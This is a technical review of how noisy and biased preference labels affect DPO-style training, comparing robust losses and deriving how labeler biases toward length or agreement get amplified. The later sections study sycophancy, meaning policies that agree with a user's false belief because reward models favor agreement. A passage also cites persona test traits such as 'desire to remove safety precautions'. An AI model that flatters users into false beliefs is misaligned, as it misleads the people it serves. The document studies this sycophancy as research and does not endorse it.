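Distributionally robust methods assume that the true distribution lies within some distance of the training data, and they minimize the loss for the worst distribution in that range, without modeling label flips. Dr. DPO applies this idea to prompts, responses and labels together. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object that this guards against prompts and responses that hardly ever occur, and that the calculation needs approximations. Their alternative, DPO-PRO, varies only the preference probabilities.

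DPO-PRO requires a soft label q, such as the 0.6 that an AI labeler might assign to one of two responses. The worst-case probability p may differ from q as long as

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q)

where ρ sets the amount of caution. The loss then uses the allowed value that most contradicts the model's current preference. For q above one half, the minimum lies where σ(z) = q − √(ρ · q(1 − q)), or at a gap of zero if that value is below one half. With ρ = 0.1, a label of 0.6 has no effect beyond holding the gap at zero, a label of 0.7 produces a gap of 0.22 instead of 0.85, and a label of 0.99 produces 3.14 instead of 4.60. Weak preferences shrink the most. With hard labels of 0 or 1, the allowed range collapses to a point, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO.

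Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, treating the scores of an existing reward model as the true preferences. They replaced each probability q with (1 − α)q + α(1 − q), which is what random flips at rate α would produce on average. A GPT-4o-mini judge then compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones:

| Method | Win rate, α = 0 | Win rate, α = 0.3 | Win rate, α = 0.6 |
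|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |

DPO-PRO leads only at α = 0.6, where most of the labels are wrong. At that noise level, any method that learns less from its labels will look robust. The paper describes DPO-PRO as better at every noise level when the reward model does the scoring, but in its own results for α = 0.3, DPO-PRO scores below both rivals (27.8% at best, against 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO).

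DPO-PRO did better on a second task, in which a Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for a simulated maternal health program in India and an AI judge assessed the resulting policies. At α = 0.3, the win rates were 63.9% for DPO-PRO, 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, the order reversed, with DPO at 55.0% and DPO-PRO at 35.3%.

### A flip rate for every pair

Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption of a constant flip rate in late 2025. Their flipping-aware loss, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own estimated flip probability N and minimizes

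−log[ (1 − N) · σ(z) + N · (1 − σ(z)) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the label that the dataset contains. If the estimates of N are right, the policy that minimizes this loss is the one that clean labels would have produced. The loss also resists memorization. Its gradient weight is the DPO weight multiplied by

(1 − 2N) · σ(z) / [ (1 − 2N) · σ(z) + N ]

If N = 0.2 and the model considers a pair's label 1% likely, the pair's weight drops from 0.99 under DPO to 0.03. If N exceeds one half, the weight becomes negative, and training pushes the model toward the response the labeler rejected.

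A logistic regression estimates N from six features of the pair: the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the policy, and of their implied rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the policy. The paper proves that the policy is right in the limit if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts the true preferences. Each guarantee assumes the other's conclusion, and neither shows that both models will become accurate when trained together.

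Replacing N with 1 − N and σ(z) with 1 − σ(z) leaves the loss unchanged, so a single pair fits equally well whether the label is right or the label is flipped and the model should prefer the other response. The policy's early learning from the reliable labels distinguishes the two explanations. In one test at a 20% flip rate, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with an initial phase that trained the flip model, and between 77% and 85% without it.

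Xu and colleagues report large gains from FA-DPO in their main results. They corrupted 40% of the labels in a version of the helpful-harmless data and trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on it. With FA-DPO, the model ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 58.6% for DPO, 60.9% for label smoothing and 56.8% for robust DPO. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 78.9% for FA-DPO and 65.0% for DPO.

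Much of this margin comes from how the researchers made the errors. They computed a flip probability for each pair from the features above, then reversed only the labels whose probability exceeded 0.8. The corrupted pairs therefore formed a recognizable group in which every label was wrong, and a model that identifies the group can correct the labels. The researchers deliberately gave the flip model in these tests only the length features, but it still separated flipped from unflipped pairs clearly. Real errors are unlikely to be this easy to separate. If a labeler gets 40% of a certain kind of pair wrong, the features that define that kind can't show which pairs are mislabeled.

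### What the losses do to a preference for length

Labeler B from the earlier example errs only when the longer response is worse, so it labels the longer response as better in 70% of pairs, even though length is unrelated to quality. The calculations below apply the formulas above to a simplified model of B's labels. They are derivations, not results from published experiments.

Start with a policy that can respond only to length, so that z is the reward gap between a longer and a shorter response. With faultless labels the longer response would win half the time, and z would be 0. A developer who measured B's error rate correctly would set e = 0.2, with these results:

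| Loss | Share of wins for the longer response at the minimum | Gap in favor of length |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing, e = 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Robust DPO, e = 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Sigmoid loss | approaches 1 | no finite value |

Robust DPO almost doubles the gap in favor of length. Its formula corrects for random flips, which always pull a share toward one half, so it raises the 70% to (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.83. That would have been the original share if the errors had been random. But B's errors pushed the share away from one half, so the correction moves it even further from the original share.

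Label smoothing reduces the gap, which looks like an advantage until quality enters the model. Suppose one response in every pair is better by a fixed amount, so that a faultless labeler would choose it 75% of the time. Let the policy assign one reward for being the better response and another for being the longer one. A labeler with random flips (Labeler A) and Labeler B, both with an error rate of 20%, then lead to these rewards:

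| Loss | A: quality | A: length | B: quality | B: length | B: length ÷ quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.62 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Label smoothing | 0.36 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Robust DPO | 1.10 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.03 | 0.75 |

For A, robust DPO restores the true quality reward of 1.10. For B, the most important column is the last, which shows how much worse a longer response can be and still outrank a shorter one. Under ordinary DPO, this threshold is 69% of the standard quality gap. Label smoothing barely changes it but shrinks both rewards by a factor of about 1.8, which has nearly the same effect as raising the KL weight β by that factor. Robust DPO makes the bias slightly worse by raising the threshold, and it magnifies both rewards.

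Symmetric losses fail for a related reason. When flip rates vary, the average loss on a pair is (1 − 2N) · ℓ(z) plus a constant. For B, the factor 1 − 2N is 1 where the longer response is better and 0.2 where it is worse. Training on B's labels is therefore equivalent to training on correct labels with five times as much weight on pairs where the longer response is better.

Nishimori and colleagues appear to claim more than this. They give the example of an annotator who favors GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality, and model it with two flip rates, one for pairs whose first response is better and one for pairs whose second is. They argue that random reordering turns the two rates into a single average rate. Reordering removes any effect of position, but it doesn't change which response GPT-4 wrote, and the labeler's errors still depend on that. If GPT-4's response always came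 first in the original data, the equivalence fails in the same way as for B. The paper does list errors that depend on the content of a pair as a limitation.

DPO-PRO leaves B's hard labels unchanged. If B instead gave soft labels of 0.7 to the longer of two equally good responses, setting ρ = 0.1 would cut the resulting gap from 0.85 to 0.22. It would also cut the gap from a justified preference of 0.7 by just as much, and it would leave a confident preference for length mostly unchanged.

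### What a better correction would need to know

A correction for B would need two flip rates rather than one: N₁ for pairs in which the longer response is worse, and N₂ for pairs in which it is better. If s is the share of pairs in which the longer response is truly better, the share of labels that it wins is s(1 − N₂) + (1 − s)N₁, so

s = (observed share − N₁) / (1 − N₁ − N₂)

With B's actual rates of 0.4 and 0, this gives (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5, and the false preference for length disappears. With rates of 0.2 and 0.2, it gives 0.83, as robust DPO does. With no errors, it gives 0.7. All three sets of error rates fit the observed share equally well but imply very different rewards for length.

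FA-DPO can vary the flip rate from pair to pair, but its features include only the size of the differences in length and implied reward between the two responses, not whether the longer one has the higher reward. FA-DPO therefore assigns the same flip rate to two pairs with the same averages and absolute differences, even if the longer response is better in one and worse in the other. B's error rate is 0 on one of those pairs and 40% on the other.

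The missing feature, the implied reward of the longer response minus that of the shorter one, would be easy to add. It does not depend on the order of the pair, so it meets the design rule that Xu and colleagues set for their features. But the policy that supplies those rewards learns from B's labels. Once it overrates long responses, it will give the longer response a higher implied reward in some pairs where that response is worse, and the flip model will treat B's errors on those pairs as correct labels.

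FA-DPO's formula also cannot describe a labeler that picks the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time. A faultless labeler would choose each response half the time, and reversing choices at a fixed rate still leaves each with half, so the formula gives 0.5 whatever the flip rate N. To fit that 70% with N below one half, the policy must treat the longer response as truly preferred at least 70% of the time. The loss would need separate flip rates for choices that favor the longer response and choices that favor the shorter one. Those rates have to come from outside the biased labels, for instance from a small set of trusted labels.

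## How much does random error cost in practice?

Researchers measure the harm from random errors by adding a known share of wrong labels to preference data and training on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test on language models in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. To know the right label for every pair, they trained a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained a much smaller policy, T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and reply helpfully in a dialogue.

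For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses, which the researchers paired at random. A simulated labeler marked one response in each pair as better, with an error rate the researchers set between 5% and 50%. After training the policy on these labels with DPO, the researchers counted how often the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the initial model's.

Below an error rate of 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained policy still beat the initial model on more than half of the prompts, but at 50% it lost more often than it won. Labels with no information still push the policy away from the reference model, probably in directions unrelated to quality.

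Gao and colleagues estimate that typical preference data has an error rate of 20% to 40%, based on published comparisons with human judgments. On their curve, cutting the error rate from 45% to 35% would help a developer much more than cutting it from 20% to 10%.

### Why the loss steepens near 50%

By the (1 − 2e)² rule, a dataset with 10% random flips is as useful as a clean one 64% as large. The share drops to 16% at a flip rate of 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. The factor 1 − 2e falls in a straight line, so it can't explain the bend in the curve on its own, but diminishing returns probably do. If a policy has plenty of labels, losing a third of them makes little difference. The curve would bend this way if each halving of the data lowered the win rate by about the same amount. Going from 0% to 10% error is equivalent to 0.6 halvings, while going from 30% to 40% is equivalent to two, as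 is going from 40% to 45%. Going from 45% to 50% removes the remaining 1%. Gao and colleagues did not fit this formula to their results, and memorized labels may add to the loss, but the formula predicts the right shape.

### Why the type of noise hardly mattered

Gao and colleagues tried three simulated labelers. The first flipped labels at random. The second, which they call stochastic, chose between responses using Bradley-Terry probabilities, computed from the gap between the gold scores divided by a temperature. The third added independent Gaussian noise to each response's gold score and picked the response with the higher total. The three led to similar win rates at the same error rate, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters rather than its type.

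That conclusion holds only for the types of noise tested. Stochastic and Gaussian noise both produce pair-dependent errors, mostly on close calls, and neither favors any feature of the responses. The paper presents Gaussian noise as a model of reward models' mistakes, but the simulation draws a new error for each response, so it is as likely to underrate a long response as to overrate it. A real reward model with a preference for length would overrate long responses as a group. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that systematic errors are harmless.

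*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) makes the same simplification. It attributes wrong labels to cognitive errors and social biases, then represents both with a single noise rate. An experiment in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) suggests that the pattern of errors, which a single rate leaves out, can greatly affect accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped at random, a DPO-trained model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell from 63.3% to 62.3%. When the flips depended on length, it fell to 51.7%.

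### Later experiments with DPO

Several 2026 papers include ordinary DPO as a baseline in tests with randomly flipped labels. *Learning Where It Matters* used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. *TUR-DPO* (2026) measured win rates on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and compared it with the same model trained on the original labels, so a score of 50% means the flips did no harm.

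| Study and measure | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Where It Matters*, accuracy | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| *TUR-DPO*, win rate | 58.7% | 56.2% | 47.6% | 42.1% | – |
| Luo and colleagues, win rate | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | – |

The measures differ between rows, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. Flipping the first 10% of labels lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, and flipping 30% lowered them by 5 to 17. These drops are consistent with the flatter part of the 2024 curve, but none of the three studies flipped enough labels to test the steep part. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, robust DPO recovered some of the drop and label smoothing made it worse, as the formulas for the two loss functions predict.

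The 0% column still includes any errors that were already in the labels. Im and Li cite an estimate that about 25% to 30% of the labels in the helpful-harmless data are wrong. If those errors are random, their factor of 1 − 2e multiplies with that of the added flips. With 25% of labels already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or a total error rate of 40%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because their gold model defined the correct labels.

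### What accuracy leaves out

Reward models can seem barely affected by randomly flipped labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing already scores 50%. A model that drops from 70% accuracy to 65% keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a quarter of its lead over chance. Errors in the held-out labels also hide part of the loss. If a random 25% of those labels are wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% is measured as a fall from 70% to 65%.

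Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps, which random flips should shrink. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as they flipped more labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the shrinkage on the helpful-harmless data with two reward models, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion). Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5, but its average score gap had already halved at a flip rate of about 16%. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

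The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25% and that larger gaps halve at lower rates, such as 19% for a pair with p = 0.9. The result for the smaller model fits this prediction. For the larger model, halving occurred at a higher flip rate than the formula allows, perhaps because the model trained for only one pass over the data or because the estimate comes from a curve fitted to five flip rates.

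To test how flipped labels affect response selection, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the one it scored highest. The model trained on the original labels then scored all the selections. Its own selections improved the score by 0.335, while those of a model trained with 50% of the labels flipped were no better than random. Yet every model, including that one, gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. A developer relying on those scores would wrongly conclude that selection was working.

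Besides weakening the signal, random flips in the study made scores correlate more strongly with response length. The correlation rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. At 50%, the scores were close to zero, but their ranking followed length even more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random flips don't add a preference for length to the labels, but as they obscure the evidence about quality, a crude pattern such as length can account for more of what remains in the scores. Picking the highest-scoring response uses only the ranking, so using a reward model like this would tend to favor long responses.

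Wu also reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. These results seem to contradict the theory that errors on close calls are relatively mild, but the theory requires an error rate below one half on each pair, and the test reversed every label in the chosen group. A labeler that finds a pair difficult is closer to tossing a coin. The theory still doesn't explain why reversing all the clearest labels did so little harm.

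### Some preferences are easier to learn from noisy labels

Im and Li's guarantee helps explain why the same error rate can do more damage on one dataset than on another. In their setting, with one cluster of examples for each preference, the error on new pairs stays near zero for flip rates up to

1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of examples, γ measures how tightly the examples cluster, and C is a constant. The second term is the safety margin below 50%. Loosening the clusters from γ = 2 to γ = 1/8 makes the margin 8.5 times as large. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 makes it about eight times smaller.

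The guarantee also covers uncertain pairs, whose labels follow a Bradley-Terry probability with a temperature, as in the stochastic noise of Gao and colleagues. Each temperature is equivalent to a flip rate, up to corrections that are negligible for a model of Llama's size. This agrees with the earlier finding that stochastic noise and random flips do similar harm, and neither favors a particular feature.

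Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's persona datasets, which test whether a model shows a given trait. They chose two traits, "willingness to make acausal trades" and "desire to remove safety precautions". In the model's representation, the average positive and negative examples were 18.3 units apart for the first trait and 5.1 for the second. Accuracy on the first trait stayed high until a larger share of the labels was flipped, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly toward 50%. The pattern was the same for DPO and two related losses.

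The effect of random error depends on the model as well as the data. An instruction-tuned version of Llama separated both traits more widely and tolerated more flipped labels, while a smaller version did worse on both counts. Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training to decide whether they need a noise-resistant method. The check takes little effort, but the evidence for it comes from a task with two clear classes. The experiments don't establish how well it works for open-ended questions, where two fluent responses may differ in many small ways.

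The effect of labeling errors also varied by task in older work with game-playing agents. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that human labelers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

### What "25% random labels" means for graded ratings

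Some preference datasets record how much better one response is than the other, as well as which is better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested the effect of noise in such ratings using a Llama-3.1-8B reward model and HelpSteer2, a dataset with seven rating levels from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). Its random-noise test replaced a share of the ratings with levels drawn at random from all seven.

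A redrawn rating is often still right about which response is better. If the original was +2, the new one is positive three times in seven, negative three times in seven and a tie once in seven. Redrawing 25% of the ratings therefore reverses only about 11% of the preferences. It leaves 75% of the average signal, as a flip rate of 12.5% would. The benchmark scores are the paper's, and the other columns follow from this arithmetic:

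| Ratings redrawn | Preferences reversed | Flip rate with the same signal | RewardBench score | RM-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Redrawing 25% of the ratings lowered the score on one benchmark by only four points and did not lower it on the other. After conversion to flip rates, the results have the same shape as the 2024 curve. On RewardBench, accuracy fell 12 points as the flip rate rose from 0 to 37.5%, and another 19 points as it rose from 37.5% to 50%.

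The paper's other test, "systematic shift noise", moves a rating one level up or down with equal probability. Scores on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when the researchers shifted every rating. This is unsurprising, because a one-level shift never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The shifts are also random in direction, whereas a labeler with a length bias would always shift ratings toward the longer response, and could turn a slight preference for the shorter one into a preference for the longer one.

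### Regularization, dropout and filtering

Gao and colleagues tested three common remedies for noisy labels. The first, a larger KL weight β, generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate. One likely reason is that random errors already shrink the learned rewards, which has much the same effect as a larger β, so raising β adds to the problem.

The second remedy, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. Higher dropout rates significantly reduced the win rate. Memorization may not have been the main problem in these experiments, or dropout may have hurt the policy's useful learning more than it helped by limiting memorization.

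Filtering worked better, but only for some types of error. The filter kept only pairs in which the better response's Bradley-Terry probability of winning, calculated from the gold scores, exceeded a threshold. This made no difference with random flips, because clear-cut pairs contain the same share of wrong labels as close ones. With stochastic and Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved the win rate in both tasks at every noise level, even though it removed more than half of the pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left too few pairs and made the results worse.

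Developers have no gold scores, so to keep only high-confidence labels they would have to estimate confidence from the AI labeler or another model. If that model favors length, the filter can make the dataset more biased by removing correct labels that favor shorter responses. For example, suppose the model adds half a point to the longer response's score, and the filter keeps only pairs whose scores differ by at least 1. If the longer response is truly better by 0.6, the model correctly prefers it by 1.1, and the filter keeps the pair. If the shorter response is truly better by 0.6, the model still correctly prefers it, but only by 0.1, so the filter removes the pair.

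## How does an error tied to length or tone become a trait of the policy?

When labelers systematically favor a feature such as length or flattery, the reward model learns to give higher rewards to responses with that feature, and optimization then makes those responses more common. Random flips shrink the differences between learned rewards but don't add a preference for any kind of response.

### The bias enters the reward

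Let φ(y) measure a feature of response y. It can be an amount, such as length, or simply 1 for responses that have the feature and 0 for those that lack it. Suppose the labeler compares true rewards but adds a bonus of b for each unit of the feature:

P(y beats y′) = σ( r(y) − r(y′) + b · (φ(y) − φ(y′)) )

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, use this model for human annotators and give each annotator a separate b. Regrouping the terms gives

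P(y beats y′) = σ( [r(y) + bφ(y)] − [r(y′) + bφ(y′)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r + bφ in place of r, so a reward model that can represent the sum will learn it and fit the labels perfectly. Unlike random flips, this kind of bias leaves no contradictions in the data, such as three score gaps that don't add up.

Collecting more labels makes the reward estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. If a labeler picks the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time, the estimated reward gap converges to 0.85, although the true gap is 0. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.07 with 1,000 labels and about 0.007 with 100,000.

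As with Labeler B's flip rates, the labels alone are not enough to determine how much of the 0.85 is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that when several annotators judge overlapping sets of pairs, their votes determine how much more biased one annotator is than another, but not the bias they all share. If a single AI labeler marks every pair, there are no other annotators to compare it with.

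A bias can also run in the opposite direction, with b below zero. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five AI judges preferred padded responses, one was roughly neutral, and one, a Claude model, leaned toward the shorter version. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models trained on data curated against verbosity score concise wrong answers above correct ones. The formulas below work for either sign of b.

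### Optimization multiplies the bonus

With the biased reward, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) · e^(bφ(y)/β)

The first two factors give the policy that error-free labels would have produced. The third multiplies the odds of a response by e^(b/β) for each unit of the feature. Because β is usually well below 1, a small bonus can have a large effect.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a bias that raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 53%. The fitted reward gap grows by only 0.12, but at β = 0.1 this multiplies the odds of that response by e^1.2, or 3.3. If the two responses were equally likely under the unbiased policy, the favored one now appears 77% of the time, so a 3-point shift in the labels produces a 27-point shift in the policy.

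For a feature that varies continuously, a normal distribution gives a simple answer. If φ has variance s² under the reference policy and is independent of the true reward, multiplying its bell curve by e^(bφ/β) produces the same curve in a new place. The mean moves by

b · s² / β

and the variance stays the same. Suppose we measure length in standard deviations, so that s = 1, and the labeler's bonus is 0.1 per standard deviation. Of two equally good responses one standard deviation apart, the longer one wins 52.5% of the time, which would be hard to notice in a sample of labels. At β = 0.1 the average response nevertheless becomes a full standard deviation longer, which is longer than 84% of the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.05 it moves by two standard deviations.

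A bonus on one feature can also shift features that nobody rewarded. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) give the formula for several normally distributed features at once: a bonus b on one feature shifts the mean of another by b/β times their covariance. They also measured a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controls for the model and the prompt. On prompts like these, a bias toward longer replies would tend to make a policy less sycophantic, and a bias toward shorter ones would tend to do the opposite.

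The formula also shows when the bias lowers quality. If the feature is independent of the true reward, the policy at a given β gets as much true reward with the bias as without it. Its responses are longer but otherwise no worse. But the extra length moves the policy further from the reference, so a developer who limits the total KL divergence must raise β and give up some of the gain in quality. If length and quality are negatively correlated, the bias lowers quality even at the same β.

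### Policies trained on Labelers A and B

The two labelers from the first example, each with an error rate of 20%, show how far apart the results can be. Take length as the only feature the policy can respond to, and call every response either long or short. The reward gap in favor of length is then 0 for Labeler A and 0.85 for Labeler B. The table gives the share of long responses under the optimal policy:

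| Labeler and share of long responses before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B, 50% | 70% | 84% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| B, 10% | 21% | 38% | 88% | 99.8% |
| B, 1% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 41% | 98% |

If half of the reference responses are long, the policy at β = 1 produces long responses exactly as often as Labeler B picks them. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.1, only about one response in 4,800 is short, although B chose the short response in 30% of pairs.

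These figures rest on several simplifications, the most obvious being that the policy ignores quality. The earlier calculation included quality, and in it ordinary DPO on B's labels gave a reward of 0.65 for being the better response and 0.45 for being the longer one. If 50% of responses are long at the start, a length reward of 0.45 raises that share to 61% at β = 1 and 98.9% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy also nearly always gives a good answer, as long as the reference policy can produce answers that are both good and long.

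The table also assumes unlimited labels, the same share of long responses on every prompt, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training usually doesn't reach it. When Ferrara and colleagues added a bias of about 1 to the labels and ran DPO at β = 0.1, the favored features went from appearing in about half of responses to appearing in between 96% and 99%, while the formula predicts more than 99.9%.

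Their results with real human annotators fit the formula even less well. In MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences, longer responses and responses with Markdown formatting won by almost the same margin, 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds respectively. DPO lengthened the answers of a model with half a billion parameters from an average of 289 tokens to 385. The share of formatted answers rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the uncertainty of the measurement. Under the formula, a bonus of 0.98 should have raised that share to 79% even at β = 1.

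One likely reason is that the log-odds count every win by a formatted response, including those it won because it was longer or better. The researchers also adjusted the formatting rate for length, which removes any formatting that came with longer answers. Yet the policy had learned some preference for formatting. Its implied rewards predicted the annotators' choices 6.6 percentage points better on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that did not. A policy can evidently rank the dataset's responses by a feature without using that feature much more in its own responses.

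### A rule for any feature and any reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in a feature without assuming a normal distribution or a constant bonus. They study agreement with a user's false belief. Their β multiplies the reward and is the inverse of the KL weight, so a larger value means stronger optimization. The formulas below use β for the KL weight instead.

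Let g(y) be any measure of behavior, and let E₀ and Cov₀ be the average and covariance over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. The average of g under the optimal policy is E₀[g · e^(r/β)] / Z, where r is now the learned reward and Z = E₀[e^(r/β)]. Subtracting E₀[g] gives the paper's central theorem:

change in g = Cov₀(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when the reference policy's responses that show it tend to have higher values of e^(r/β). For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance splits into simpler parts:

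change in share = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of reference responses with the feature, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among them, and m₀ is the average among the rest. For Labeler B at β = 1, p is 0.5. If short responses have a reward of 0, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 2.33. The change is 0.25 × 1.33/1.67 = 0.20, which takes the share from 50% to 70%, as in the table.

Under weak optimization, meaning a large β, the formula reduces to

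change in share ≈ p(1 − p) · Δ / β

where Δ is the mean reward gap, the average learned reward of responses with the feature minus the average of those without it. The approximation is close for Labeler B at β = 1, where it gives a rise of 21 points instead of 20. At β = 0.1 it gives 212 points, which is impossible, so there it can at most indicate a direction.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap back to the labels. They consider only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the log-odds that the labeler prefers the agreeing response, averaged over mixed pairs drawn from the reference policy. If a Bradley-Terry model can match the labeler's preferences, the statistic equals the mean reward gap, so a labeler with a positive statistic produces a reward that favors agreement.

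If no set of scores can match the preferences, the gap may be smaller than the statistic. Suppose the actual and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and differ from each other by 5 percentage points on average. The gap could then be up to 0.56 smaller than the statistic. In one constructed case with four responses, the statistic is 0.32 while the gap is slightly negative.

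Unlike length, agreement depends on the prompt as well as the response. A labeler who favors agreement may reward opposite claims in responses to two users with opposite views, so a dataset that covers both sides of an issue equally can still teach sycophancy. A labeler who shares the user's misconception will also prefer the agreeing answer, even without meaning to flatter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

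They present their analysis as support for replacing human raters with explicit rules or oversight by AI models. But the derivation uses only the probabilities with which a labeler prefers each response, so it applies equally to human and AI labelers. It therefore supports switching to an AI labeler only if that labeler's statistic is closer to zero than the human raters'.

Best-of-N sampling from the reference policy obeys a similar rule. If U is the share of reference responses whose reward is no higher than that of a given response, then

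change in g = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

If only length affects the reward and half of the responses are long, best-of-4 sampling returns a long response unless all four candidates are short. It therefore returns a long response 94% of the time, whether the reward gap between long and short responses is 0.85 or 0.01, because only the ranking matters. In practice, other features also affect the reward and often outweigh a small gap.

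### Testing the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is..."), and in others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

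On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. On the remaining prompts, the reward favored correction, so optimization should make the policy less sycophantic there.

In a second test of this prediction, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling with a different language model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had not yet gone through preference training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses, so some match between the gap and the change in sycophancy was to be expected. Still, the test shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses can predict the direction of drift in another model's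 ordinary responses.

A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because preference training changes much more than the response to one reward gap.

Part of the measured gaps may reflect style rather than agreement, because the instruction to support the user probably also made responses warmer and more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. The 30% to 40% figure is also not an estimate for AI labelers, because the researchers chose only reward models trained on human comparisons.

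### Where the average gap misleads

A labeler can prefer agreement in most mixed pairs and still produce a negative mean gap. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 0.41, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of −4.60. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs, but its average reward is −0.09 because the tenth response's very low reward outweighs the small positive rewards of the other nine.

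Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist no matter how often the agreeing response wins. In this case, though, the negative gap is misleading. If half of the reference responses agree with the user, the exact formula predicts less agreement only when β is above about 10. At β = 0.1, the policy no longer produces the terrible agreeing responses but still produces the ordinary ones, and 98% of its responses agree.

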